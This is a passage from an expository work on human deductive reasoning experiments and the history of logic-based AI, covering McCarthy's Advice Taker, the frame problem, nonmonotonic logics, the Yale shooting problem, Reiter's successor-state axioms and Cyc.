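As Trippas and colleagues describe this theory, people tend to accept a believable conclusion if it fits the first model they construct, but search for counterexamples if the conclusion is unbelievable. The theory fits the results for invalid arguments in the Plymouth experiment, where acceptance fell from 92% when conclusions were believable to 8% when they were unbelievable. It fits the results for valid arguments badly, because valid arguments have no counterexamples, and students who searched properly should have accepted many more than 46% of those with unbelievable conclusions. The theory also predicts that people will distinguish valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusions are unbelievable, and the 22 studies taken together don't show this.

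### Cards as evidence

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that people in these experiments treat the tasks as problems of probability. Someone facing the four cards wants to learn as much as possible about the rule, and a card is worth turning if the other side is likely to change her mind about it.

Suppose she assumes the cards are a sample from a large pack in which a tenth of the cards have vowels and a fifth have even numbers. She thinks it equally likely that the rule holds throughout the pack and that letters and numbers are unrelated. If the rule holds, all the vowels are on even-numbered cards, so half of the even-numbered cards have a vowel on the back. If letters and numbers are unrelated, only a tenth do. She can therefore learn quite a lot by turning over the 4. An odd-numbered card never has a vowel on the back if the rule holds, and has one only a tenth of the time if letters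 and numbers are unrelated. The 7 will therefore nearly always have a consonant on the back, and she would learn little from it.

One can measure in bits how much a person learns from each card. One bit is what she learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. On average she gains about 0.61 bits from the A, 0.15 from the 4, 0.05 from the 7 and 0.01 from the K. People's preferences among the cards follow the same order. Given these assumptions, choosing the 4 over the 7, which logicians count as a mistake, is a sensible choice of evidence.

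The assumptions matter, though. If half the cards had vowels and half had even numbers, the 4 and the 7 would be equally informative. The instructions also usually ask about only the four cards on the table, not a larger pack, and turning over the 4 is useless for testing the rule on those cards. In the drinking problem, a police officer wants to catch offenders, not find out whether the law is true, so the beer drinker and the 16-year-old are the people to check.

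This approach also changes how one looks at belief bias. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues argue in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* that probabilistic theories do not need the usual contrast between being logical and being biased by one's beliefs. In ordinary life, it is reasonable to weigh an argument against what one already knows. But the Plymouth students were told to take the passage as true and say what necessarily followed, and by that standard many of them got it wrong.

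Gaines (2010), in *Human Rationality Challenges Universal Logic*, quotes Chater, Oaksford and two colleagues as saying that they aim for "rational description, without ascribing rational calculations" to the mind. Their formal theory describes what people do without assuming that they calculate bits, and it leaves open how they do it.

### Did the experimenters use the wrong logic?

Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen accept that participants' answers often violate classical logic but deny that this makes the participants illogical. Gaines reports that they trace many puzzling results to people interpreting the task differently, with each interpretation calling for a different logical system. An experiment Ruth Byrne published in 1989 is the clearest case for this view. *Solving Syllogisms is Not Intelligence* (2025), an essay, uses the experiment to win sympathy for people who refuse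 to reason by the logician's rules.

Suppose we know that Amy will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one. Almost everyone concludes that she will study late there. Byrne added another premise, that Amy will study late in the library if it is open. Classical logic is monotonic, so the conclusion still follows, but 62% of Byrne's participants did not draw it.

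They were right under a nonmonotonic logic, in which a conclusion may have to be withdrawn when a new fact is added. Stenning and van Lambalgen read the first premise as "if Amy has an essay to write, and nothing unusual prevents it, she will study late in the library". The reasoner assumes there is no obstacle until one is mentioned. The added premise raises the possibility that the library is closed, and nobody has said that it is open, so the conclusion no longer follows. The rules of this logic are as exact as those of classical logic. Defenders of mental logic argue instead that the added premise makes people doubt the original one. On this account, people still have modus ponens but no longer accept the premise they would apply it to, which is the sort of case Harman had in mind when he separated implication from changes of belief.

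Stenning and van Lambalgen also deny that the two card problems have the same form. Many people understand "if there is a vowel, there is an even number" as a generalization that tolerates exceptions, so a single exception doesn't refute it. Others wonder whether they still need to turn over the 7 once they have seen the back of the A. Neither difficulty arises with a drinking law, because it applies to each drinker separately and remains the law however many people break it.

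This account has its own weakness, because almost any answer will count as logical if a psychologist may choose both the interpretation and the logic after seeing it. Avoiding this requires independent evidence of how the participants understood the question, which Stenning and van Lambalgen tried to get by talking to people as they worked on the cards. Gaines warns more generally that a psychologist's choice of tasks can shape a theory so much that it describes the tasks better than the people.

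The Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria's 1931 interviews in Uzbekistan show how large such misunderstandings can be. *Solving Syllogisms is Not Intelligence* recounts one in which Luria told a 37-year-old villager that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man declined to answer because he had never seen them. A younger man listening then said that, going by Luria's words, they were white. The villager apparently took the question as a request for testimony. One interview can't establish whether he could have drawn the inference if he had agreed to reason from the premises alone, but a psychologist who only marked his answer wrong would have learned little about his reasoning.

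### Deduction and the language areas of the brain

These theories leave open whether people reason in their own language. If they do, the areas of the brain that process language should become more active as a deduction gets harder, and severe damage to those areas should impair reasoning.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*. They scanned 23 adults as they judged short arguments about things such as the size and colour of a block. Some arguments required modus ponens and others the harder modus tollens, but the sentences were otherwise similar. The signal from the language areas was about 1.55 percentage points higher when participants read sentences than when they read strings of made-up words. It differed by only −0.04 points between modus tollens and modus ponens,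 which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although participants were slower and made more mistakes on modus tollens. Other areas in the frontal and parietal lobes did respond more to modus tollens.

This comparison isolates only the extra work that the harder arguments require. The language areas were very active during both kinds, as expected when people have to read the premises, so the scans alone can't rule out that the easy inference happens there. The researchers therefore also tested two men with extensive damage to the language areas, who had trouble working out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". One man discovered 19 of 25 rules for turning one list of numbers into another, and the other discovered 39 of 40, about as many as healthy people their age. Both scored roughly two standard deviations above average on a test that involves completing a pattern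 of shapes.

These results are impressive, but neither test is purely deductive, since both require guessing a rule from examples. Researchers could not test these patients with verbal syllogisms. Both men had also acquired language long before their injuries, so we can't tell from their performance whether a person could learn to reason without language.

In *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) studied how brain damage affects deduction. They gave 24 comparison problems to 98 patients with damage on one side of the brain and to 48 healthy people. In one such problem, Mary is braver than John, who in turn is braver than Michael, and the participant has to say whether Mary must be braver than Michael too. Healthy participants got 83% right, patients with damage towards the back of the brain 79%, and patients with frontal damage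 72%. On problems whose premises did not settle the answer, patients with right frontal damage scored 48%, compared with 66% for those with left frontal damage. On the remaining problems, the two frontal groups did not differ reliably.

In most people the language areas are on the left, so this is further, indirect evidence that deduction depends on something else. But this evidence covers only comparisons. A smaller lesion study that Mole and colleagues discuss found the reverse, with left but not right frontal damage impairing performance on problems that all had definite answers. Scan results are also mixed. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, a study of native signers, found that left-hemisphere language areas were more active in a reasoning task than in a fill-in task. But activity in a scan doesn't show that an area is necessary for the task, and people have to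 understand a problem posed in signs before they can solve it.

Adults can probably draw deductive conclusions without using the brain's language areas for the inference itself. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, a preprint related to Kean's study, describes a separate network of frontal areas that responds during deduction, induction, multiplication and division. These findings don't count against mental logic, whose rules are supposed to operate on abstract symbols and not on English sentences. If people reason with mental models instead, areas for imagery and working memory should be active. Kean and colleagues leave the choice between the two theories to future brain scans.

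### How much of the premise is true

The evidence suggests that people don't consciously use formal logic in ordinary reasoning. Someone who deliberately applied the rules would turn over the 7, and would not accept the argument about cigarettes just because its conclusion is true. All four theories, including mental logic, agree on this point.

The experiments refute the idea that people simply follow classical logic, because content affects people's answers and new premises make them withdraw conclusions. But the experiments do not support the claim that no logic describes what people do, since a nonmonotonic logic yields the answer most people gave about Amy. If Rips, Braine and O'Brien are right, people routinely apply logical rules without knowing it. The dispute between the four theories is unresolved, and each explains some result better than its rivals do.

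The experiments don't settle whether someone who builds a reasoner needs a formal theory, because psychologists studied reasoners that already existed. But after more than half a century of studying people, psychologists still disagree about how a person solves a puzzle with four cards. The indirect lesson for designers is that being able to experiment on a working reasoner evidently doesn't guarantee understanding it soon.

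### Why mathematicians formalized logic anyway

The premise also assumes that people reason well, which is only partly true. They do well in familiar situations but much worse when only the form of an argument matters. A defender of logic can argue that mathematicians formalized it because unaided reasoning had led even the best of them into error.

In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published an apparent proof that a convergent sum of infinitely many continuous functions is itself continuous. Five years later Niels Henrik Abel pointed to a sum of sine waves that has jumps. The trouble lies in the difference between "for every point there is a number of terms that gives a good enough approximation" and "there is a number of terms that gives a good enough approximation at every point". The two are easy to confuse in ordinary prose, but in modern logical notation they are visibly different formulas.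 Gottlob Frege introduced the first such notation in 1879 to keep unnoticed assumptions out of proofs.

The reply doesn't show that mathematicians think in formal logic. *People are rational; but are they logical?*, a column published by the Mathematical Association of America, argues that they don't find their proofs by logical reasoning. It holds that an expert solves a new problem mainly by repeatedly recognizing what type of problem it is, then writes the proof afterwards as a justification. If so, the errors that led to formalization are a reason to use logic to check what a reasoner produces, but the reasoner itself may work in some other way.

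Formalization did not end error, either. Frege later built a formal system for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that its axioms led to a contradiction. Frege had believed the faulty axiom, and line-by-line checking would not have exposed it. But he had stated it so exactly that Russell could prove it wrong in a few steps, and Frege saw at once that Russell was right.

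## McCarthy's programme to write common sense in logic, 1958 to 1991

A machine could reason in formal logic even if people don't. John McCarthy proposed such a machine at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958, in a talk published as *Programs with Common Sense* (1960). His Advice Taker would store what it knew as sentences in a formal language and deduce further sentences from them. Whenever it deduced a sentence that gave an order, it would carry it out. Nils Nilsson's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, drafted in 1987 and published in 1991, calls this the first serious proposal for an intelligent system whose knowledge consists of sentences.

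McCarthy was still pursuing this plan nearly thirty years later. His *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) discusses programs that represent knowledge in logical languages and select actions by logical inference. Colleagues called those who shared this aim logicists.

### Telling a machine how to get to the airport

McCarthy's reasons for using logic concerned learning. Arthur Samuel's draughts program already improved by adjusting the weight it gave to each feature of a position, but McCarthy thought no existing or proposed method of this kind could discover an abstract principle of the game. A machine could also try arbitrary behaviours, represented for instance as networks of artificial nerve cells. He expected interesting behaviours to be extremely rare among them, and a small change in an idea to seldom correspond to a small change in the network. He compared the method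 to mutating an animal's blueprints, which would usually produce a wart or parts that don't meet.

McCarthy started from the principle that a program can learn only what somebody could tell it. People mostly instruct each other by describing a situation and saying what they want, and the teacher doesn't need to know how the pupil's brain works. McCarthy wanted to instruct a machine the same way. He said a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows.

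In his example, a person at a desk at home wants to get to the airport, and the car is at home too. The premises include these:

- at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county), at(airport, county)
- at(x, y), at(y, z) → at(x, z)
- walkable(home), drivable(county)
- want(at(I, airport))

One rule allows a person to walk between any two places within a walkable area. The desk and the car are both at home, so the person can walk from the desk to the car. Another premise is that whoever goes somewhere is then there. A similar rule allows driving between any two places within a drivable area if the person is at the car. Home and the airport are both in the county, so walking to the car and then driving gets the person to the airport. The last premise is that if a plan brings about something wanted, its first step should be done. The program deduces do(go(desk, car, walking)), and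 deducing that sentence causes the program to act.

McCarthy worked out this argument himself. He conceded that he couldn't fully explain how the program would find the 16 premises among everything in its memory, or how it would derive the conclusion from them. At first, the deduction routine would only write down every one-step consequence of the sentences it received, and any intelligence would lie in the procedures that chose those sentences.

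In *Discussion of the Paper*, the record of the exchange after the talk, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the idea half-baked and focused on this gap. He doubted that any program could separate the relevant facts in the universe from the irrelevant ones for an arbitrary problem. He also denied that "walk to your car" followed from the premises in any serious sense, since a taxi might be cheaper, the person might cancel the flight, and nobody had said what time it was.

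McCarthy replied that he intended the deduction to be faultless, though nobody could guarantee the premises, and that he never meant the example to be practical. He believed that even an example this small raised the conceptual difficulties, and that adding complexity would be easy once they were solved.

Bar-Hillel's taxi example shows a fault in the last premise, under which the program should take the first step of every plan that would work. If the program also knew about taxis, it would deduce both that it should phone for one and that it should walk to the car. Classical logic makes this worse, because a later fact, such as a flat tyre, cannot remove a conclusion the program has already deduced.

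### Situations, and the frame problem

The Advice Taker's premises also contain no times, so the sentence at(I, desk) is still among them when the person reaches the airport. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, fixed this with a notation called the situation calculus. They still wanted a program that "decides what to do by inferring in a formal language" that some strategy will reach its goal.

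A situation is the state of the whole world at an instant, and a fluent is a property that can hold in one situation and fail in another. At(I, desk, S₀) says that the person is at the desk in the starting situation. The term do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. (McCarthy and Hayes used a longer term that also named the person acting.) The situation after walking and then driving is do(drive, do(walk, S₀)). An effect axiom describes what an action changes:

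At(I, desk, s) → At(I, car, do(walk, s))

A program can plan by proving that a situation exists in which the person is at the airport, then extracting the actions from the proof. Cordell Green's program QA3 planned this way in 1969.

Driving from home requires the car to be at home. We have At(car, home, S₀), but we need At(car, home, do(walk, S₀)), which says that the car is still there after the walk. This doesn't follow from the axioms, because none of them says that walking to a car leaves it where it was. One has to add a frame axiom:

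At(car, home, s) → At(car, home, do(walk, s))

McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem, the need to state what each action leaves unchanged, when they tried to prove that somebody could look up a telephone number and then dial it. They had to state that a person who has a telephone still has it after consulting the directory. In a passage quoted in Lenhart Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, they remarked that n actions and m fluents (properties that can change) might require mn such conditions. With 50 actions and 100 properties, that is up to 5,000. If each action changes two properties, effect axioms cover 100 of the pairs, and the designer has to write 4,900 more sentences stating that an action does not change a property. Each new action can add nearly another hundred.

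The axioms may also be false. Schubert points out that in a world with other people, nothing guarantees that one's possessions, or the person one wants to call, will stay put while one looks up a number.

Richard Fikes and Nilsson avoided the 4,900 sentences with a planning program called STRIPS. For each action they listed the facts it adds and the facts it deletes, and the program left all other facts unchanged. In *Rigor mortis* (1991), a reply to Nilsson, Lawrence Birnbaum observed that this is the opposite of logicism. STRIPS updates its list of facts by a fixed procedure, without deducing that the other facts still hold. The simple version works only if an action has the same effects in every state of the world.

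### Minsky's challenge and the logics of 1980

In 1974 Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, published a widely read paper against using logic. He proposed storing knowledge in "frames", structures that describe a stereotyped situation such as a birthday party and supply default details. *Frame Axioms*, a university teaching note, points out that these frames are unrelated to the frame problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Minsky's challenges to the logicists included building very large bodies of knowledge, reasoning efficiently, representing knowledge about how to direct reasoning, and revising beliefs flexibly. The entry suggests that most researchers would now see these as problems for any approach, including Minsky's.

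The demand for flexible revision was also a complaint about monotonicity, the property that adding new facts never removes old conclusions. Some logicists tried to meet this demand within logic. In 1980 McCarthy, Raymond Reiter, and Drew McDermott with Jon Doyle each published a different kind of nonmonotonic logic.

They needed such a logic because everyday rules have endless exceptions. In an example of McCarthy's that Nilsson repeats, a car will start if there is fuel in the tank and somebody turns the key, unless the carburettor is broken, the tank also contains water, there is a potato in the exhaust pipe, or something else is wrong. Nobody can list all the exceptions in advance, a difficulty called the qualification problem.

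McCarthy's method, circumscription, adds a label for exceptions and then assumes that there are as few of them as possible. The rule about swans becomes:

∀x(Sx ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Wx)

This means that every swan that isn't abnormal is white. If all we know about the bird on the pond is that it is a swan, this rule alone doesn't imply that it is white, because the bird may be abnormal. But circumscription considers only the minimal models, which are the interpretations that satisfy the axioms and in which the set of abnormal things can't be made smaller without violating an axiom. Nothing is abnormal in these models, so the bird is white. If we then learn that it is black and that nothing black is white, the bird is abnormal in every model. The program withdraws its conclusion about this bird but still concludes that other swans are white, and it avoids the contradiction that arose in classical logic.

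Reiter's default logic instead uses rules such as "if a bird is a swan, and nothing we have concluded implies that it isn't white, then it is white." Databases already worked similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an airline's system, which reports that there is no direct flight from Detroit to Bologna when it finds none in its records.

The new logics also seemed likely to solve the frame problem. A designer could replace 4,900 frame axioms with one rule saying that a property that holds before an action still holds afterwards unless something abnormal happens, and then minimise the abnormal events.

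### A gun, a wait and a shot

Steve Hanks and McDermott showed in 1986, and at greater length in 1987, that this plan can fail on a story with three actions. The example became known as the Yale shooting problem. Fred is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at Fred. We have the following axioms:

1. Alive(S₀). Fred is alive at the start.
2. Loaded(do(load, s)). After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
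3. If the gun is loaded, shooting kills Fred, and this is an abnormal event because it ends his being alive.
4. Any property that holds before an action holds after it, unless the action is abnormal with respect to that property.

Everyone concludes that Fred dies. But these axioms have two kinds of minimal model:

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormal event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
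| Intended | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | The shot ends Fred's life |
| Unintended | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | The gun stops being loaded during the wait |

At least one event must be abnormal. If the wait is normal, the gun is still loaded when it is fired, and axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal. If the shot is normal, the gun can't have been loaded, so something abnormal happened earlier. Minimising abnormality rules out some strange outcomes, such as Fred dropping dead during the wait, because the shot from the loaded gun would still count as abnormal and his early death would add a needless second exception. But the intended and unintended outcomes have one exception each, and neither set of exceptions contains the other. Circumscription therefore doesn't favour either outcome, and yields only what is true in both, that either Fred is dead or the gun became unloaded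 during the wait.

Birnbaum reports that other nonmonotonic logics allowed the same unintended outcome. Many researchers offered repairs, and several amounted to preferring stories in which things change as late as possible. This preference gives the right answer here, because Fred's death comes after the wait. But if we also learn that Fred survived, the repaired theory implies that the gun became unloaded in the last instant before the shot, which is implausible.

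Birnbaum argued that we expect Fred to die because we prefer events to have causes we know about. Our confidence depends on how completely we think we know the causes. If a hundred years pass between loading and firing, we are less sure. If we leave the room, come back, and then see Fred survive the shot, we suspect that somebody unloaded the gun while we were out. This explains the story better than "change happens late" does, but Birnbaum didn't develop it into an exact theory.

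### Reiter's axioms and what they assume

In 1991 Reiter, building on earlier work by Schubert and others, showed how to handle many such stories in classical logic after all. He replaced the frame axioms with one successor-state axiom for each property, which covers every action at once. Suppose there is also an action of unloading. With ↔ for "if and only if", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the axioms are:

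- Loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload)
- Alive(do(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

The gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if it was loaded before and the action wasn't unloading it. Fred is alive afterwards if he was alive before and the action wasn't firing a loaded gun at him. We also need axioms to make actions with different names distinct. Waiting is then not unloading, so the gun is still loaded after the wait, and the shot kills Fred. This is the only possible outcome, and we don't have to minimise anything to derive it.

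For 50 actions and 100 properties, a designer needs 100 successor-state axioms, 50 axioms defining when each action is possible, and the routine axioms about names. Each successor-state axiom mentions only the actions that affect its property. If every action affects two properties, the 100 axioms contain about 100 clauses describing these effects, and the designer no longer needs thousands of statements that an action leaves a property unchanged.

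The saving depends on the strong assumption that the designer has listed every way each property can change. Under the first axiom, a loaded gun stays loaded unless somebody unloads it (the "if" half), and an unloaded gun stays unloaded unless somebody loads it (the "only if" half). Designers also have to work out indirect effects themselves, for example that driving a car moves the suitcase in the boot. Brachman and Levesque (2005) list further limits of the basic formalism in their teaching slides. It can't express how long an action takes, that two actions happen at once, or hidden actions by outsiders.

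The last of these matters in Fred's case. Suppose someone tells a program with Reiter's axioms that the three actions took place and that Fred is still alive. The axioms imply that he is dead, and in classical logic the program can prove anything from this contradiction. The axioms also rule out the explanation that somebody unloaded the gun unseen. A designer can avoid the contradiction by allowing for such possibilities, but then the program can no longer prove that Fred will die.

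Reiter's axioms solve the frame problem for a planner that knows every relevant action, such as a robot in a well-run warehouse. They don't specify how a reasoner should revise its beliefs when it encounters something its designers left out. Harman had distinguished this kind of revision from implication.

### Is logic a privileged language?

By 1991 the logicists were also defending their basic assumptions. Nilsson stated three theses: that intelligent machines will have knowledge of their surroundings, that the most versatile ones will hold it declaratively, as sentences and not just as procedures for particular tasks, and that the language of those sentences must be at least as expressive as first-order logic.

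He supported the second thesis by arguing that a program can use a sentence for purposes its designer never foresaw, while knowledge built into a procedure is useful only for the task the procedure performs. If the thesis were wrong, people would have to encode similar knowledge again for every application, and he thought there were too many applications for that. He added that the thesis was "still just a thesis".

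He supported the third thesis by pointing to what weaker languages can't express. Some can't express that a box is blue or green without specifying which, or that something is false without specifying what is true instead. Others can't express that all boxes are green without listing them. This is a good argument against those languages, but it doesn't show that a reasoner should do most of its reasoning in first-order logic, because a language can be expressive enough and still be slow or awkward to reason in.

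Alex Pentland and Martin Fischler had made this objection in *A More Rational View of Logic*, their 1983 reply to an earlier address by Nilsson. They granted that anything exact can be stated in logic, but said the same is true of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and of Bayesian decision theory, a way of choosing actions using probabilities and values. Biologists could also describe living cells in terms of quantum mechanics, but they don't, because the description would be too complicated to use. Pentland and Fischler thought logic was the natural choice for setting out proofs and checking the consistency of reasoning, but not for interpreting incomplete and conflicting evidence.

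Pentland and Fischler's main example involves two backpackers who want to divide a load fairly according to body weight without making either pack too cumbersome. The fair ratio is the solution of a sixth-degree equation, and no exact formula for it is available. Pentland and Fischler said that a program that applied a theorem prover to the axioms of algebra would get no answer, while one that guessed a ratio, measured the error and improved the guess would soon have a useful answer. This overstates the case, because although a theorem prover can't print a formula that doesn't exist, it can in principle prove that the answer lies between two very close decimals. The example does show that deduction can be a foolish way to find an answer even when it is a good way to confirm one.

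Patrick Hayes also defended logic, arguing in 1979 that Minsky's frames were largely a new notation for things one could already say in first-order logic. Nilsson likewise counted frames as sets of declarative sentences. In his *Naive Physics Manifesto* of the same year, Hayes urged researchers to write down what people know about the everyday physical world before deciding which program would use it. According to Birnbaum, Hayes accepted that carefully worded English would do at first, but thought researchers would soon need formal notation.

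### Knowledge for no particular purpose

Birnbaum called Hayes's manifesto persuasive and historically important. He credited the logicists with making the content of knowledge a respectable subject of research, and with doing much to win the argument for declarative knowledge. But he complained that they had then neglected content to pursue an unattainable ideal, a description of what an agent knows that is completely independent of what the agent does with it.

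His best evidence came from Green's QA3. On harder problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, QA3's success depended on how Green had formulated the axioms. It could find the solution with one set of axioms and never find it with another that had exactly the same consequences. Green also noticed that the program wasted effort by applying facts about a problem where it needed facts about the programming language it was writing in. Sorting facts by their use would have helped, but it would not change what follows from the axioms, so a theory of knowledge based only on implication cannot capture the distinction.

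Knowledge can be useful for many purposes without being independent of all of them, so Birnbaum didn't conclude that every task needs its own knowledge. He suggested that researchers begin with an approximate account of what a program needs to know, write a first version of the program, and improve the two together.

Nilsson had conceded much of this. He wrote that the most important part of the problem was inventing a suitable way to divide the world into objects, properties and relations, and that logic offered no special insight into how to do it. He didn't think this counted against logic, because anyone who gives a machine declarative knowledge has to do the same work.

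McDermott's change of mind was more damaging because he had been a logicist himself. In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), he argued that the programme depended on the assumption, seldom stated by its supporters, that much of thinking is deduction. If that is false, there is little reason to expect that one can write down what people know as axioms before choosing a program to use them. Birnbaum agreed that the logicists should first have asked how people and machines use knowledge. Instead, they embraced deduction because it justified the use of logic.

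Nilsson answered that deduction was only one component of reasoning, and that logicists also studied induction and default assumptions. He also thought that anyone who considered logical languages inadequate for describing the world would have to doubt the languages of science too, whose theories are useful even though later observations will show most of them to be inaccurate. The comparison supports using logic to express theories, but it doesn't answer McDermott's point, because scientists don't get their theories by deduction and need judgement to decide when and how to apply them.

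The quarrel was also about meaning. In the logicists' account, a machine's sentences describe the world through their models, the interpretations that make all of them true. Birnbaum objected that inconsistent beliefs have no models, so a single mistake in a large body of knowledge would make all of it meaningless. He reports McDermott's summary that the logicists had adopted this account because a notation must have a semantics and there was no other candidate. Birnbaum replied that the lack of a better theory doesn't make a bad one good. The same reply applies to a defender of logic who argued in 2013 that there was no viable alternative to it as a theory of reasoning.

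### Which criticisms reach the designers' theory

Much of this criticism applies only to logic as the language a machine reasons in. Bar-Hillel's worry about finding the relevant premises, Minsky's demand for efficiency and Green's trouble with the Tower of Hanoi all concern a program that has to find proofs while it runs. Designers who use logic to analyse a machine can spend months on a proof and choose whatever axioms suit them, and the machine itself can use a faster method. Nilsson himself guessed that efficient reasoning systems would work mostly by direct computation on data structures and keep deduction as a fallback.

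Inconsistency is also more of a problem for the machine than for its designers. Designers who find a contradiction in their theory can stop and repair it, as Frege tried to do after Russell's letter, but a robot that finds one while crossing a road has to keep moving.

The Yale shooting problem is more serious for the designers. They want a formal theory so they can tell in advance what a machine will conclude, but a few simple axioms had consequences that experts hadn't expected. Birnbaum doubted that anyone could work out what circumscription implies for a large body of knowledge. He also thought that plain English would have exposed the faults in the proposed repairs sooner. But the exact statement of the axioms let Hanks and McDermott prove that the unintended outcome was possible, and Reiter's version makes the missing assumption about unseen causes explicit.

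The criticism about content applies to the designers at least as much as to the machine. Pentland and Fischler recalled a thought experiment in which a formal description of elementary calculus is identical, symbol for symbol, to one of Napoleon's battle at Waterloo. Only the people using the description determine which subject it is about. Likewise, a proof that a machine is safe applies to the actual machine only if somebody has connected the proof's symbols to the right things in the world, and the rules of logic can't check that connection.

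McCarthy's claim that implementing a kind of reasoning requires a logical account of it remains controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The entry also reports smaller successes for formalization in robot planning, systems of communicating agents, and reasoning about how physical devices behave. By the end of the 1980s, probability had become the better tool for many problems of uncertainty that nonmonotonic logicians had hoped to solve. None of this settled whether the programme had failed because logic was the wrong language or because nobody had yet written down enough common sense. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project had already begun writing that knowledge down by hand.

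## Cyc: forty years of knowledge written in logic

Lenat founded Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and led it until he died in 2023. He wanted a program to have the everyday knowledge people take for granted, and he thought people would have to write it down piece by piece. Cyc is the longest test so far of whether anyone can build a general reasoner by hand in a formal language.

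Lenat's earlier programs had convinced him that this was necessary. He gave one of them, AM, a few hundred rules of thumb for doing mathematics and 100 simple concepts to start from. AM and its successor, Eurisko, produced discoveries that surprised him, but eventually stopped producing new ones. He had expected computing time to be the limit, but concluded that the programs contained too little knowledge about the world.

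### A million things that everybody knows

Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, argued that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of the knowledge it contains about that task. They called this the Knowledge Principle. Their evidence included Dendral, a program Feigenbaum had helped build to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form reduced this to about 14.7 million, and further chemical knowledge reduced it to about 1.1 million. Rules for interpreting one more kind of measurement left a single candidate.

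They added a Breadth Hypothesis that, to handle unexpected situations, a program also needs very general knowledge to fall back on and knowledge of distant subjects from which to draw analogies. The expert systems of the time, which gave advice in one narrow field, had neither, so a program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles.

Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that people know about a million such things. Marvin Minsky had suggested that a person stores four lasting memories an hour, which gives 800,000 over the 200,000 hours from birth to age 21. Lenat's team multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 new concepts each and got 900,000. Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted that fewer than a million frames, or entries for concepts, would greatly improve a program's performance. They expected writing the frames to take about ten years,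 200 person-years of work and $50 million. The program could then learn faster by reading than by having people type in knowledge. After roughly another decade, they expected its knowledge to be as broad and deep as a person's, and the program would then do its own research.

They were much less sure of this timetable than of the Knowledge Principle. In the profile *DOUG LENAT*, Lenat spoke of having a 2 to 10% chance of dramatically affecting how the world works, and said one should take such a chance.

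### How logic came into it

Lenat and Feigenbaum, who were not logicists, counted the hope of axiomatizing the world and deducing everything as one of their field's wishful ideas. They wrote that "formalizing has never driven any early science along." Cyc began with frames much like Minsky's and with simple if-then rules.

The team turned to logic because frames couldn't express enough. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of "every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother". The sentences look alike, but all Swedes share one king and they don't all share one mother. In logic, the first becomes "there is a king x such that, for every Swede y, x is y's king", and the second becomes "for every Swede y, there is an x such that x is y's mother". By the late 1980s the team was writing its knowledge in CycL, which includes first-order logic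 and also allows statements about other statements, such as what one government wants another to fear.

In CycL the relation comes first and question marks indicate variables. The rule that people love their children looks roughly like this:

(implies (and (isa ?x Person) (parent ?x ?y)) (loves ?x ?y))

It means that if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y. Lenat and Marcus use this rule in an example about a woman who sees her daughter take her first step. Is she smiling? The program supposes that she isn't and looks for a contradiction:

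1. A daughter is one's child, and people love their children, so the woman loves her daughter.
2. People who see an event know who did what, so she knows that her daughter has taken a first step.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant. So she is happy.
4. People smile when something makes them happy, so she is smiling, which contradicts the supposition.

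Each step is valid, but the rules are only usually true, so Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument, not a proof. They concede that long chains of such rules can lead to errors, and they say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If an argument depends on 100 rules that each hold in 99% of cases, and the exceptions are independent, all 100 hold only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but knowing that the steps are valid doesn't help much in deciding how far to trust it.

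Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them. Suppose most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc selects the more specific argument and concludes that Fred speaks Basque. It can withdraw this conclusion if more specific information about Fred is added. Harman had pointed out that rules of implication don't determine which belief to give up. Cyc's designers wrote rules of thumb for making that choice, without a general theory of belief revision.

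### Contexts, or how to live with contradictions

A large body of knowledge contains many contradictions, and in classical logic a single contradiction is enough to prove any statement. Cyc's designers dealt with this by assigning each assertion to one or more contexts, which they call microtheories. For example, Jedi exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real-world context. Other contexts cover a year, a place, a profession or the beliefs of a group of people. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

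A context also makes assertions shorter, because rules about 2023 don't each have to begin "in the year 2023". Cyc can also reason about the contexts themselves. It has a rule, for instance, that Canadian professional hockey is a special case of hockey and of Canadian sports. Combining contexts is difficult, because if P is true in one context and "if P then Q" is true in another, the designers need further rules to determine where Q holds.

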